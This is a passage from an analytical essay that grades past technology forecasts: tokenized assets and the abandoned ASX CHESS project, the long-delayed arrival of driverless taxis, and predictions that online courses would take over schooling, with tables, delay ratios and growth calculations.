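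On 26 November 2026, RWA.xyz's *Networks* listed $41.2 billion of distributed assets and $451.7 billion of represented assets. Two assets on one network made up $405 billion of the represented total. Stablecoins came to another $273.6 billion. The table compares these totals with BCG's forecasts for 2026, which were $5.2 trillion in its 2022 report and $1.0 trillion in its 2025 report.

| What counts | Total, November 2026 | Share of 2022 forecast | Share of 2025 forecast |
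|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed assets | $41 billion | 0.8% | 4% |
| Distributed assets and stablecoins | $315 billion | 6% | 31% |
| Distributed and represented assets | $493 billion | 9% | 49% |
| All three | $766 billion | 15% | 77% |

The 2022 forecast was too high by all of these measures. It excluded stablecoins, so the fair comparison is with either 0.8 or 9 percent. Even its figure for 2022, $310 billion, was more than seven times the value of distributed assets four years later. The 2025 forecast looks much more accurate if everything is included, and adding tokenized bank deposits, which RWA.xyz's totals leave out, would bring it closer still. But most of that apparent accuracy comes from stablecoins and the two very large bookkeeping entries.

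The timing error understates how far this forecast missed. BCG and ADDX expected $3.1 trillion in 2025, so at the end of 2026 the forecast is only about a year overdue. Its minimum delay ratio is about 1.3, barely enough to fail Mullins's 30 percent test, yet distributed assets would have to grow 75-fold to reach the predicted amount. When a forecast is unresolved, the shortfall in quantity can reveal a failure years before the delay does.

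The World Economic Forum survey's forecast date of 2027 hasn't arrived yet, but the 58 percent of respondents who expected 10 percent of global GDP to be stored on blockchains by 2025 were wrong. Cryptocurrencies were worth roughly $3 trillion at the end of that year, according to BCG, while 10 percent of global GDP was more than $11 trillion. The gap has widened since then because crypto prices have fallen.

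Growth rates, like totals, depend on which assets are counted. DTCC's *Unlocking Value in Tokenized Real-World Assets* quoted an RWA.xyz total of $15.2 billion in early 2025. In March 2026, Blockhead's *Tokenized Real-World Assets Hit $25 Billion, Nearly Quadrupling in a Year* used RWA.xyz data that put the year-earlier total at $6.4 billion. RWA.xyz had probably moved some assets out of this total and into the represented category. The market nearly quadrupled under the new definition, but the published total rose by only about two-thirds, from $15.2 billion to $25 billion.

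In less than three years, BCG cut its forecast for tokenized assets in 2030 from $16.1 trillion to $9.4 trillion. The real cut was larger because the new total also included stablecoins and deposits. Ledger Insights calculates that without them, the new forecast was about $6.4 trillion, or 40 percent of the original. Someone who read only the 2025 report would see a forecast of $0.6 trillion for 2025 and might judge it reasonable, without knowing that BCG had earlier expected $3.1 trillion from a narrower set of assets.

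In 2023 Citi forecast $4 trillion to $5 trillion in tokenized assets by 2030. It has kept that total, which Sharma and colleagues say is still "in the right ballpark", but they now expect most of the value to come from listed shares and US government debt, with much less from private markets.

### The Australian Securities Exchange's CHESS project

Australia made the most ambitious attempt to put a national share market on a blockchain-style system. Since 1994, the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) has used a system called CHESS to record who owns shares and to settle trades. In January 2016, ASX bought a stake in Digital Asset, a New York start-up, and hired the company to build a prototype replacement. In December 2017, ASX announced that it would go ahead with the replacement, becoming the first major exchange to commit to such a system.

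ASX would run the new ledger itself. Brokers and other firms could keep their own synchronised copies of the records that concerned them, which would save them from constantly checking their books against ASX's. Firms that didn't want a copy could go on exchanging messages with ASX. The launch date kept moving:

| Date of announcement | Planned launch | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | March–April 2021 | About 2.5 years |
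| June 2020 | April 2022 | Almost 2 years |
| October 2020 | April 2023 | 2.5 years |
| August 2022 | Late 2024 at the earliest | At least 2 years |

After almost four years of work, ASX was hardly any closer to launching the system. It attributed part of the delay in 2020 to the pandemic, when record trading volumes showed the system would need more capacity. In 2022 it asked the consultancy Accenture to review the software. Accenture found that the main application was only 63 percent complete and that the design was too complex. The software also had trouble processing many linked transactions at once, a serious problem because CHESS settles a whole day's trades in one batch.

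On 17 November 2022, ASX stopped the project and wrote off A$245 million to A$255 million before tax, and its chairman apologised. Brokers and software suppliers had spent years preparing their own systems, and ASX later offered up to A$70 million to support them through the next attempt. In 2023 it chose a conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services that doesn't use a blockchain, with clearing due in 2026 and settlement in 2029. If ASX meets the 2029 date, the replacement will be complete about eight years after the launch date it set in 2018.

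In 2024 Australia's securities regulator sued ASX over its statements in February 2022 that the project was "progressing well" and on track for April 2023. In December 2024 the old CHESS failed to complete a day's settlement, and ASX postponed it to the next business day.

Many tokenization projects struggle to attract users, but brokers would have had to use whatever ASX built, because it ran the only settlement system for Australian shares. Its project to replace CHESS failed because the technology wasn't ready for the task. Blockchains had already handled smaller tasks. In August 2018, the World Bank issued an A$110 million bond in Australia and managed it on a blockchain. The capability date for a single bond is therefore 2018 at the latest, but the CHESS project never established one for a national share market.

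### Why other projects have moved slowly

A token's value depends on the legal claim behind it. Sharma and colleagues warn that holding a token may not give the owner an enforceable right to the asset, especially if an intermediary goes bankrupt or the parties are in different countries. For example, a land registry usually won't treat a token as a title deed, so most property projects set up a company to own the building and tokenize the company's shares. Investors then depend on ordinary company law and still need lawyers and administrators.

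Early projects also lacked a regulated form of money on the blockchain. The bond could move in seconds, but the payment still went through the banks, which ruled out atomic settlement, where both transfers happen together or not at all. Buyers can now pay in stablecoins, but they have to obtain them in advance, which ties up cash. Stablecoin supply has also been shrinking, and CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) reports that November's $14.8 billion fall was the sharpest in any month since May 2022. Citi expects $1.9 trillion of stablecoins by 2030, which would require supply to grow about 60 percent a year from the November total.

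Tokenizing an asset also doesn't create buyers for it. Kumar and colleagues expected tokenization to free up wealth in assets that are hard to sell, such as property, art and private companies, but so far it has mostly been used for assets that people could already trade easily. According to Sharma and colleagues, government debt, other bonds and money market funds made up more than 55 percent of the market in April 2026, and gold and other commodities about 34 percent. Tokenized real estate came to about $165 million worldwide, and RWA.xyz's *Global Market Overview* showed in November that the largest single property token was worth $95 million.

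The remaining obstacle is a version of the two-sided problem Mondex faced. A bank gains little from a ledger its trading partners don't use, and by May 2025 financial firms had adopted at least 72 different ones. Investors in early blockchain bonds often had to join a new platform for a single trade. Until everyone has moved, each firm has to run both the old and new systems, so its costs rise before they fall. Ripple and BCG add that many institutions hold back because tokenization threatens businesses that make money for them now.

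### Has the outlook changed?

The best argument that this time is different is that firms central to American finance are now involved. DTCC, which holds the central records for most US securities, received regulatory clearance in late 2025 to tokenize assets in its custody. As of June 2026, it planned to start a three-year pilot late that year. The New York Stock Exchange planned a platform for round-the-clock trading, subject to approval, and Nasdaq had permission to trade and settle certain shares as tokens. In January 2026, the US securities regulator confirmed that putting a security on a blockchain doesn't change the rules that apply to it.

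These changes address several of the obstacles. DTCC's tokens keep the existing legal ownership, and its customers don't have to find new trading partners. *A holistic view of real-world assets* (Armani, 2026) also reports that tokenized shares grew from $61 million to $2.47 billion in a year.

Even so, Citi's forecast requires extraordinary growth. It starts from about $17 billion in April 2026, which leaves roughly 4.7 years until the end of 2030:

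$$\left(\frac{5{,}500}{17}\right)^{1/4.7} \approx 3.4$$

The market would have to multiply by 3.4 every year. To reach Citi's low case of $2.7 trillion, it would have to almost triple every year. The next table instead starts from RWA.xyz's November total of $41.2 billion and applies different growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Basis for the rate | Total at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.75 | Assumption by McKinsey | $0.4 trillion |
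| ×2.3 | Growth in the year to August 2026, from Armani | $1.3 trillion |
| ×3 | Growth in the year to April 2026, from Sharma and colleagues | $3.7 trillion |
| ×3.3 | Rate needed for Citi's base case | $5.5 trillion |

Citi's base case requires the market to keep growing for four more years at slightly more than the fastest of these recent rates. In the month to 26 November, the value of distributed assets fell by almost 4 percent. A large DTCC programme could quickly enlarge the market by tokenizing existing securities in bulk, but many of those tokens might count as represented assets. A grader in 2030 would then have to decide whether a new bookkeeping system for existing securities was what Citi had forecast.

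Nearly half of the $5.5 trillion is US shares. Sharma and colleagues note that small investors account for 20 to 25 percent of trading, and sometimes 35 percent, and assume that a tenth of this activity will move to tokens. They conclude that about 3 percent of the US share market, or $2.6 trillion, will be in tokens. This step is weak because it applies a percentage of trading to the value of all shares. Someone who buys and sells the same $1,000 of shares every day adds a lot to trading volume but very little to the value of shares held as tokens. Citi's high and low cases are the base case multiplied by 1.5 and 0.5, so they don't test this assumption.

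Most of these forecasters also sell related services. ADDX runs an exchange for tokenized assets, and Ripple sells blockchain payment services and issues a stablecoin. BCG advises banks on digital assets, and Citi has its own digital-asset business. Outside contributors to Citi's report include people from Securitize, Consensys and other companies that build tokenization systems. These companies know the market well, and some contributors are frank about weak demand and poor liquidity. McKinsey advises banks too, yet its forecast for 2030 was the lowest in the table.

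## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars took much longer to build than technology companies and carmakers had promised. Most of the companies had given target dates between 2016 and 2021. Unlike the blockchain system for Australian shares, the cars eventually worked well enough to carry paying passengers. By late 2026, driverless taxis were running in more than a dozen American cities, but they provided only about one in 10,000 trips nationwide.

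SAE International, an engineering body, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 (none) to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but it works only in certain places or conditions, such as one city in good weather. A level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), nobody claimed to have one at the start of 2026.

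### What the companies promised

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Other companies soon announced their own dates. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) lists most of the promises below.

| Made | Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | A driverless service opened to the public in 2020 |
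| 2015 | Baidu | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers by 2020 | Baidu runs robotaxis instead |
| 2016 | Lyft | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Lyft closed its self-driving project in 2021 |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Ford pulled out of its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| 2018 | General Motors (GM) | The same, by 2019 | GM closed its self-driving company, Cruise, in 2024 |
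| 2019 | Tesla | A car without a steering wheel or pedals in about two years | Production began in 2026 |

Outside forecasters were just as confident. According to Gizmodo, Business Insider in 2016 expected 10 million self-driving cars within four years, though some would still need a driver at times. The same year, the World Economic Forum estimated that driverless vehicles would bring society $3.1 trillion in benefits by 2021.

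Carmakers had a commercial reason to join in. Max Warburton, an analyst quoted in Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, said people had told carmakers' executives "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs, until it wore the executives down. American bankers had felt similar pressure over the checkless society. Some of the evidence was also misleading. In 2016, Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself, but a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage it, and Rinehart reports that the car crashed.

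Some forecasts were more careful. Gizmodo found that Honda had predicted in 2017 that it would have a level 3 car on the market by 2020. The car came out in March 2021, about three months late, but it was much easier to build than a car without a steering wheel. McKinsey, which had no car of its own to promote, predicted in a 2017 report that level 4 vehicles would arrive within five years, but only for particular uses in particular areas, and warned that proving their reliability might take years.

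### From family cars to taxis

When the companies made these promises, most people took "self-driving car" to mean a family car whose owner would say where to go and then sleep or read in the back. Brooks points out that the phrase now usually refers to a taxi service like Uber, but without drivers. Ford's plans changed in this way before its deadline. In 2019 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Argo AI said that the car due in 2021 would not be for sale and would operate only in one part of a city, at limited speed.

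Taxis suit an expensive and unfinished technology better than private cars do. In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover explains that a taxi can earn money all day to pay for its sensors and computers, while most private cars are in use for an hour or two. A fleet owner can also maintain the sensors properly and keep staff on call to help a car that gets stuck. A taxi company can decline trips outside the streets it has mapped, but the buyer of a family car would be unlikely to accept that limit.

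Tesla kept selling to private owners and called its driver-assistance system "Full Self-Driving", although a person had to supervise it constantly. Shladover says this confused the public so much that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, announced that it would stop using the term "self-driving". Tesla now adds "Supervised" to the product's name.

Because the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed, the date a grader assigns to the technology depends on which meaning they use. Taxis can already drive themselves in mapped areas, but a private car can't yet take its owner anywhere without supervision. Baidu's promise to Chinese consumers is therefore still unresolved, even though its taxis work.

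### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who built robots at MIT and later founded Rethink Robotics, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He also keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of those had come due by January 2026. By his reading, none had come true, either on time or later, although some executives had withdrawn theirs.

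Brooks grades strictly and doesn't count a car as driverless if it can call on a person for help, even a remote one. Waymo's remote staff look at the car's camera images and answer a question or tell it where to go, but the car normally does the driving. Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, and Brooks wrote in 2024 that this was "NOT DRIVERLESS". He assumed the same of Waymo because it had not clearly said otherwise.

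Brooks wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. Newer figures suggest that Waymo's need it much less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state regulator data showing 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one stop every 200 miles, or one every 25 rides. Staff may help more often than this, since a count of stops could miss help they gave while a car was moving.

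A more lenient grader would accept Waymo's taxis and might count some of the eighteen predictions as late rather than unfulfilled. The choice of predictions is a bigger limitation. Brooks compiled the chart as a reminder of how strong the hype was, so zero out of eighteen shows how badly the boldest executives did but can't give the failure rate for all forecasters. Honda's forecast would have been close to a success.

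### From demonstrations to a working taxi

The modern effort began with driverless-vehicle races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 none of the 15 entries finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best drove about 7 miles. A Stanford team won the following year. In 2007 the cars had to drive 60 miles on an urban course while obeying traffic laws and merging with other vehicles. Google hired members of the Stanford team in 2009.

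In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, took a ride around Palo Alto in a Google self-driving car. He found the ride perfect and thought the technology was very close. Google gave what it called the first fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, and it covered only part of the Phoenix area.

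The capability date therefore depends on the place and the road. It is 2020 for wide, sunny suburban streets and about 2024 for San Francisco, where Waymo opened its service to everyone that year. Freeways are harder to date because Waymo began taking passengers on them in California in November 2025 but has since had to stop twice. In September 2026, Waymo opened in Denver, where it will have to drive in snow regularly.

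### How many people use them

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its fleet is about 4,000 cars.

Tesla is the second-largest American operator by fleet size. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, but Tesla hasn't explained whether the 10 million miles include trips with a supervisor on board. Its Austin cars appeared to be running without supervisors by August 2026, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In September, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.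 Texas had registered 45 by then, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).

Amazon's Zoox also uses cars without human controls, and it started charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). In China, Baidu was already providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide run their own fleets.

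Although these numbers are large for a new taxi company, they are a tiny share of American travel. Federal travel surveys from 2017 and 2022 imply that Americans make between 700 million and 1 billion trips a day by all means of transport. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, or roughly one trip in 10,000, and adding Tesla and Zoox would not change that share much. Waymo's California rides in September 2026 were up 50 percent on a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would take more than 11 years to get from one trip in 10,000 to one in 100. If rides doubled every year, it would take almost seven.

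### How late three of the forecasts were

| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Signed error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can use self-driving cars (Brin, Google) | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | +3 years | 1.6 |
| Tesla makes a car without a steering wheel or pedals (Elon Musk) | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | +5 years | 3.5 |
| Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars (John Zimmer, Lyft) | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet | at least +5 years | at least 2 |

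All three fail Mullins's 30 percent test. Brin's result depends on whether one counts the free rides that Waymo began giving selected families in Phoenix in April 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel. If those rides count, his prediction came true a few months before its deadline.

Brin and Musk each forecast that something would become available, and in both cases it eventually did. Zimmer's was the only adoption forecast of the three, and it is far from coming true. Lyft provided about 828 million rides in 2024, or 16 million a week. Even if every Waymo passenger had booked through Lyft, driverless rides would be about 3 percent of that number.

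### Why the last part was slow

Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, told Autocar that engineers could get 80 percent of the way "very, very quickly", but that people would accept only zero accidents once the car was driving itself. Karpathy calls the remaining work a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. A car needs many nines because mistakes can kill people.

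The remaining failures come from events too unusual to plan for individually. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was watching television on her phone. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

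#### Proving that a car is safer than a person

Deaths are so rare per mile that a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars cause fewer of them. Nearly 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023, over about 3.25 trillion miles. The rate, r, was therefore about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of covering m miles without a death would be e to the power of minus rm. To be 95 percent confident that the cars are safer, a company needs to drive far enough without a death to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

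$$e^{-rm} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.26 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 238 \text{ million miles}$$

One death during the test raises the required distance to about 377 million miles, and two raise it to 500 million. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next 10 million. At the faster pace, 238 million miles would have taken 24 years. At the pace of its California fleet in the third quarter of 2026, they would take less than two years. A company therefore needs a big fleet to prove that its cars are safe, but regulators and passengers want some proof before they accept one.

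Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. At least two people have died in crashes involving them, in both cases after another vehicle ran into the Waymo. The national death rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include these two, and Waymo would need about 500 million miles to show that its rate is lower. It would need more if people drive more safely than average on the streets where it operates. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles may not reflect how safe its current cars are.

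Less serious crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's own analysis of the 270 million miles found 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but still little evidence on deaths alone.

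#### Remote staff, maps and empty miles

Investors had put at least $160 billion into autonomous vehicles by late 2022, according to an estimate that Rinehart cites. Operating the cars is also expensive, because companies map each area in detail before opening there and people have to clean and charge the cars. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which an ordinary taxi driver would do for no extra pay.

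The cost of remote help depends more on the worst day than on the average one. California's 161,824 stops in a quarter come to about 73 an hour, which about six people on duty could handle if each stop took five minutes. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals in a single day, and staffing for such a surge would leave most of the team idle the rest of the year. Waymo responded by changing the software so that cars would request help less often.

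The amount of help cars need also rises with the distance they drive, with or without a passenger. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or it may have been moving cars into position for new areas.

#### Permits and the end of Cruise

Robotaxi companies in the US need permission from different authorities in different places. California regulates testing, driverless operation and paid rides, and in August 2026 it allowed Waymo to expand from five counties to 18. Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area cars still carry human drivers because of the state's rules (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*), and the company has grown mainly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Zoox had to offer free rides until the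 federal government gave it an exemption for cars without steering wheels. The exemption covers at most 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

Regulators can also take permission away. On 11 November 2026, California barred driverless Waymos from freeways. Three had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 a few days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's fixes after similar incidents in May hadn't worked. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had in the spring. Sataua reports that the ban will last until Waymo convinces the state that its cars deal safely with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

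One accident can halt a driverless service, as happened to Cruise, the first company to run a regular one in a major city centre, in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise wasn't fully open with the authorities about the accident, and California suspended its licence. GM halted the service within weeks and closed the business in December 2024, after spending billions of dollars on it. The company's conduct contributed to the shutdown as well as its software, so a forecaster looking only at the technology would have missed it.

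### Where the sceptics were wrong

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He didn't concede that his prediction was wrong, because Waymo uses remote staff and rarely drops him right at his house.

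If San Francisco counts, Brooks's signed error is −8 years and his delay ratio is 0.43, so his forecast fails Mullins's test as clearly as Brin's does. Brooks named only the earliest possible year, so his real expectation may have been further off. His ban on remote help makes his own forecast look better and the executives' look worse. A grader who relaxes the ban has to relax it for both, in which case the executives' forecasts were several years too early and Brooks's was at least eight years too late.

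Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. Eight months later, the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin, though in very small numbers. Autocar suggested in 2019 that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away outside Phoenix, but San Francisco had paid driverless rides by 2022. Shladover expected lorries and parcel deliveries to come before city taxis, which face much more complicated streets, but taxis have grown fastest. It is too early to judge his broader forecast that nationwide use would take decades.

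Brooks also predicted that robotaxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo began 2026 in five cities with plans for ten, and it had reached 14 by September. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To meet the second target, Waymo would have to expand its fleet to five times its October size in 14 months.

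## Online learning

American high schools were already teaching whole courses for credit over the internet in the late 1990s. Forecasters expected online courses to take over much of secondary education within about a decade, and some expected universities to close. Online courses did spread, especially in colleges, but mostly alongside ordinary classes instead of replacing them.

### Edison and Drucker

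Thomas Edison made a similar forecast about film in July 1913, when he told a reporter that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces this and similar remarks to the original interviews. Edison had listed about 4,000 subjects to film and planned to rent films to schools for $8 a week. NYU's *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes his confidence partly to his financial stake in educational film. In February 1925, Edison admitted that film had so far succeeded more as entertainment than as education, blamed educators for not responding, and predicted that textbooks would remain the main way of teaching for only ten more years.

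In March 1997 the management writer Peter Drucker told *Forbes* magazine that "thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics." His argument was mainly about cost. He said college costs had been rising as quickly as health care costs, while satellite and two-way video could deliver lectures "at a fraction of the cost" (quoted in Jones, *Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*). *Transforming the University to Serve the Digital Age* (Duderstadt, 1998) reports that some deans at the University of Michigan attacked the forecast by email. Duderstadt, the university's former president, took it more seriously and expected new competitors to break up the universities' monopoly.

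Drucker's forecast isn't due until March 2027, but it has almost no chance of coming true. Only 17 percent of the about 20 million US college students studied entirely online in autumn 2019, according to AALS's *Pandemic drives growth in number of students taking classes* (2021).

### The forecast in *Disrupting Class*

In 2008 Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, published *Disrupting Class* with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson. They predicted that about half of US high school courses would be online by 2019, up from about 1 percent in 2007.

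The forecast came from Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. In this theory, a new product starts out worse than the established one but cheaper or simpler, so its first users are people who would otherwise have nothing. It then improves until the established product's customers switch. In schools, the first users would be students who wanted an advanced course their school didn't offer, had to retake a course they had failed, or couldn't leave home.

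The authors used a substitution curve to put a date on the switch. Farmer (2013), in *MOOCs*, explains the method. A forecaster divides the number of people using the new technology by the number using the old one, plots that ratio on a logarithmic scale, and extends the line until the ratio reaches 1. If s is the share of courses online, k is the slope of the line and t₀ is the year when half of courses are online, then:

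$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k\,(t - t_0)$$

This is the logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100 percent. THE Journal's *Half of High School Classes Could Be Online by 2019* (2008) gives enough figures to reproduce the result. Online courses had grown 22-fold since 2000, so their share that year was about 0.045 percent. The ratio therefore rose from 0.00045 to 0.0101 in seven years, which gives a k of 0.44. To reach 1, it had to grow another 99-fold:

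$$\frac{\ln 99}{0.44} \approx 10.4 \text{ years}$$

That puts the halfway point in 2017. The authors also expected the share to reach 10 percent within six years, which implies a slightly flatter line and a halfway point between 2018 and 2019. Christensen told Trotter (2008), in *Online Education Cast as ‘Disruptive Innovation’*, that the halfway point might come in 2017 or 2020.

The real uncertainty was much larger because the early figures were unreliable. eSchool News' *Top 10 ed tech stories of 2009* (2009) reports 45,000 online enrolments in 2000, which fits the 22-fold growth. But the US Department of Education counted 317,000 online courses in 2002–03, according to Education Week's *Classroom Technology Explainer* (2017). Growth from 317,000 to a million by 2007 gives a k of only 0.23 and moves the halfway point to about 2027. The two counts may have covered different kinds of course,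 but the forecast date depended on the choice between them.

Fixing the ceiling at 100 percent mattered even more. A curve that levels off at 10 percent can pass through the same points for 2000 and 2007, and in 2004 the two curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. By 2019, the curve with the 100 percent ceiling reaches 67 percent, while the other is just below 10. The enrolment figures gave no reason to prefer the higher ceiling; confidence in it came from the theory and from other industries.

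### What the enrolment figures showed

In *Is K-12 public education being disrupted?*, Reilly (2017) collected figures showing that the number of American schoolchildren taking at least one online or partly online course rose from 700,000 in 2005–06 to about 2.5 million in 2011–12. Their share of all pupils rose from 1.5 to 5 percent. Growth was roughly exponential until 2012, at about 23 percent a year, although Reilly describes growth up to 2015 as "steady, but not exponential". The forecast required growth of almost 50 percent a year.

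Refitting the line in 2012 would have moved the halfway point to about 2026, and that was only the date by which half of pupils would be taking at least one online course. Getting half of all courses online is a much harder target, since most high school students take six or more.

Education Week cites an estimate that pupils took 4.5 million online courses in 2014–15 to supplement their ordinary schooling. At six courses each, about 15 million public high school students would take 90 million courses, so these supplemental courses made up at most about 5 percent, and probably less because the 4.5 million included younger pupils. Full-time online schools had fewer than 400,000 pupils, who would add less than three percentage points. The forecast curve implied about 14 percent by then.

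Nobody measured the share in 2019. Horn's *Hype, Hope and Humblepie for Predictions About Digital Learning* (2019) reports that researchers stopped collecting the data behind the forecast in 2007. Other figures leave little doubt that the share fell short of the forecast. Only 26.3 percent of American schools normally offered any fully online course before the pandemic, according to *Online courses*, a table from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. The figure was probably higher for high schools. Digital Learning Collaborative's *Snapshot 2019* (2019) counted 946,709 supplemental course enrolments in the states that reported them for 2016–17, and more than half were in Florida.

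### The courses that didn't exist

The main problem was that a human teacher ran almost every online high school course. Andrew Zucker, an education researcher who had studied one of the first online high schools, pointed this out in *Lost in Cyberspace* (2008), within months of the book's publication. If half of courses moved online with human teachers, half of all high school teachers would have to teach online, and schools would save nothing on teaching. Florida's online school, the largest in the country, received 11 percent more per course than an ordinary school did for teaching and administration.

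The expected savings depended on software doing much of the teaching. Zucker wrote that courses taught this way "basically don't exist". The capability date for online courses with a teacher is therefore about 1997, but courses cheap enough to fit the theory had no capability date at the time of the forecast.

*Disrupting Class* predicted that the cost per student would fall by 15 percent each time enrolments doubled, until it was a third of the 2008 level. This reasoning was partly circular, because the growth in enrolments that would lower costs itself depended on lower costs. The prediction was also slightly too optimistic even at that rate, because going from 1 to 50 percent of courses takes between five and six doublings, which would cut the cost to about 40 percent of the 2008 level. Reilly cites a 2015 estimate that a good full-time online school cost 93 to 98 percent as much as a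 traditional one.

Johnson, who co-wrote the book, later gave a similar explanation in the Center of the American Experiment's *“Just missing” online learning projections* (2019). He said that the software had not improved as much as its early progress suggested, and that schools strongly resisted fundamental change. Full-time online schooling also needed an adult at home to supervise, which many families couldn't provide, and some states capped the number of pupils.

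### Was the theory right?

John Watson, who had tracked online enrolments for years, defended the book in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right* (Watson, 2019). He argued that its theory also predicts that established organisations will struggle to use a new technology well. Christensen had said in 2008 that schools "as they are now structured cannot do it". Schools did not do it, and Watson credits the book with explaining why its own forecast might fail.

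The defence is partly fair, because online courses did start where the theory said they would, in advanced subjects and for students retaking courses. Frost (2011), in *A response to whether online learning is disrupting education*, reported that schools were using online learning most in these areas, and that his company, PLATO Learning, had recently added courses in them. But the predicted date came from the next step, in which the new providers improve and take over, and Watson agrees that this never happened in public schools. If the theory counts as right whether new providers take over or schools stay the same, it can't be used to predict which would happen by 2019.

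Many schools also added online material to ordinary lessons, which educators call blended learning. Reilly notes that this looks like what the book had dismissed as "cramming", or fitting a new technology into old habits. In 2013 Christensen and Horn added a category of "hybrid" innovations to the theory and wrote that replacing the traditional classroom might take "quite long".

The forecasters also changed their wording. By 2013, *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow*, in Education Next, described the predicted courses as online "in some form or fashion". The Christensen Institute, which Christensen and Horn founded, later described them as "powered by computer-based learning". Horn's 2019 review cites a survey in which 58 percent of teachers used educational technology on most days, though he says this hardly confirms the forecast. That survey would count a teacher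 who shows a video in class every day, even though the course is not online. In 2011, Frost had expected online learning to reach 50 percent well before 2019 under the most inclusive definition.

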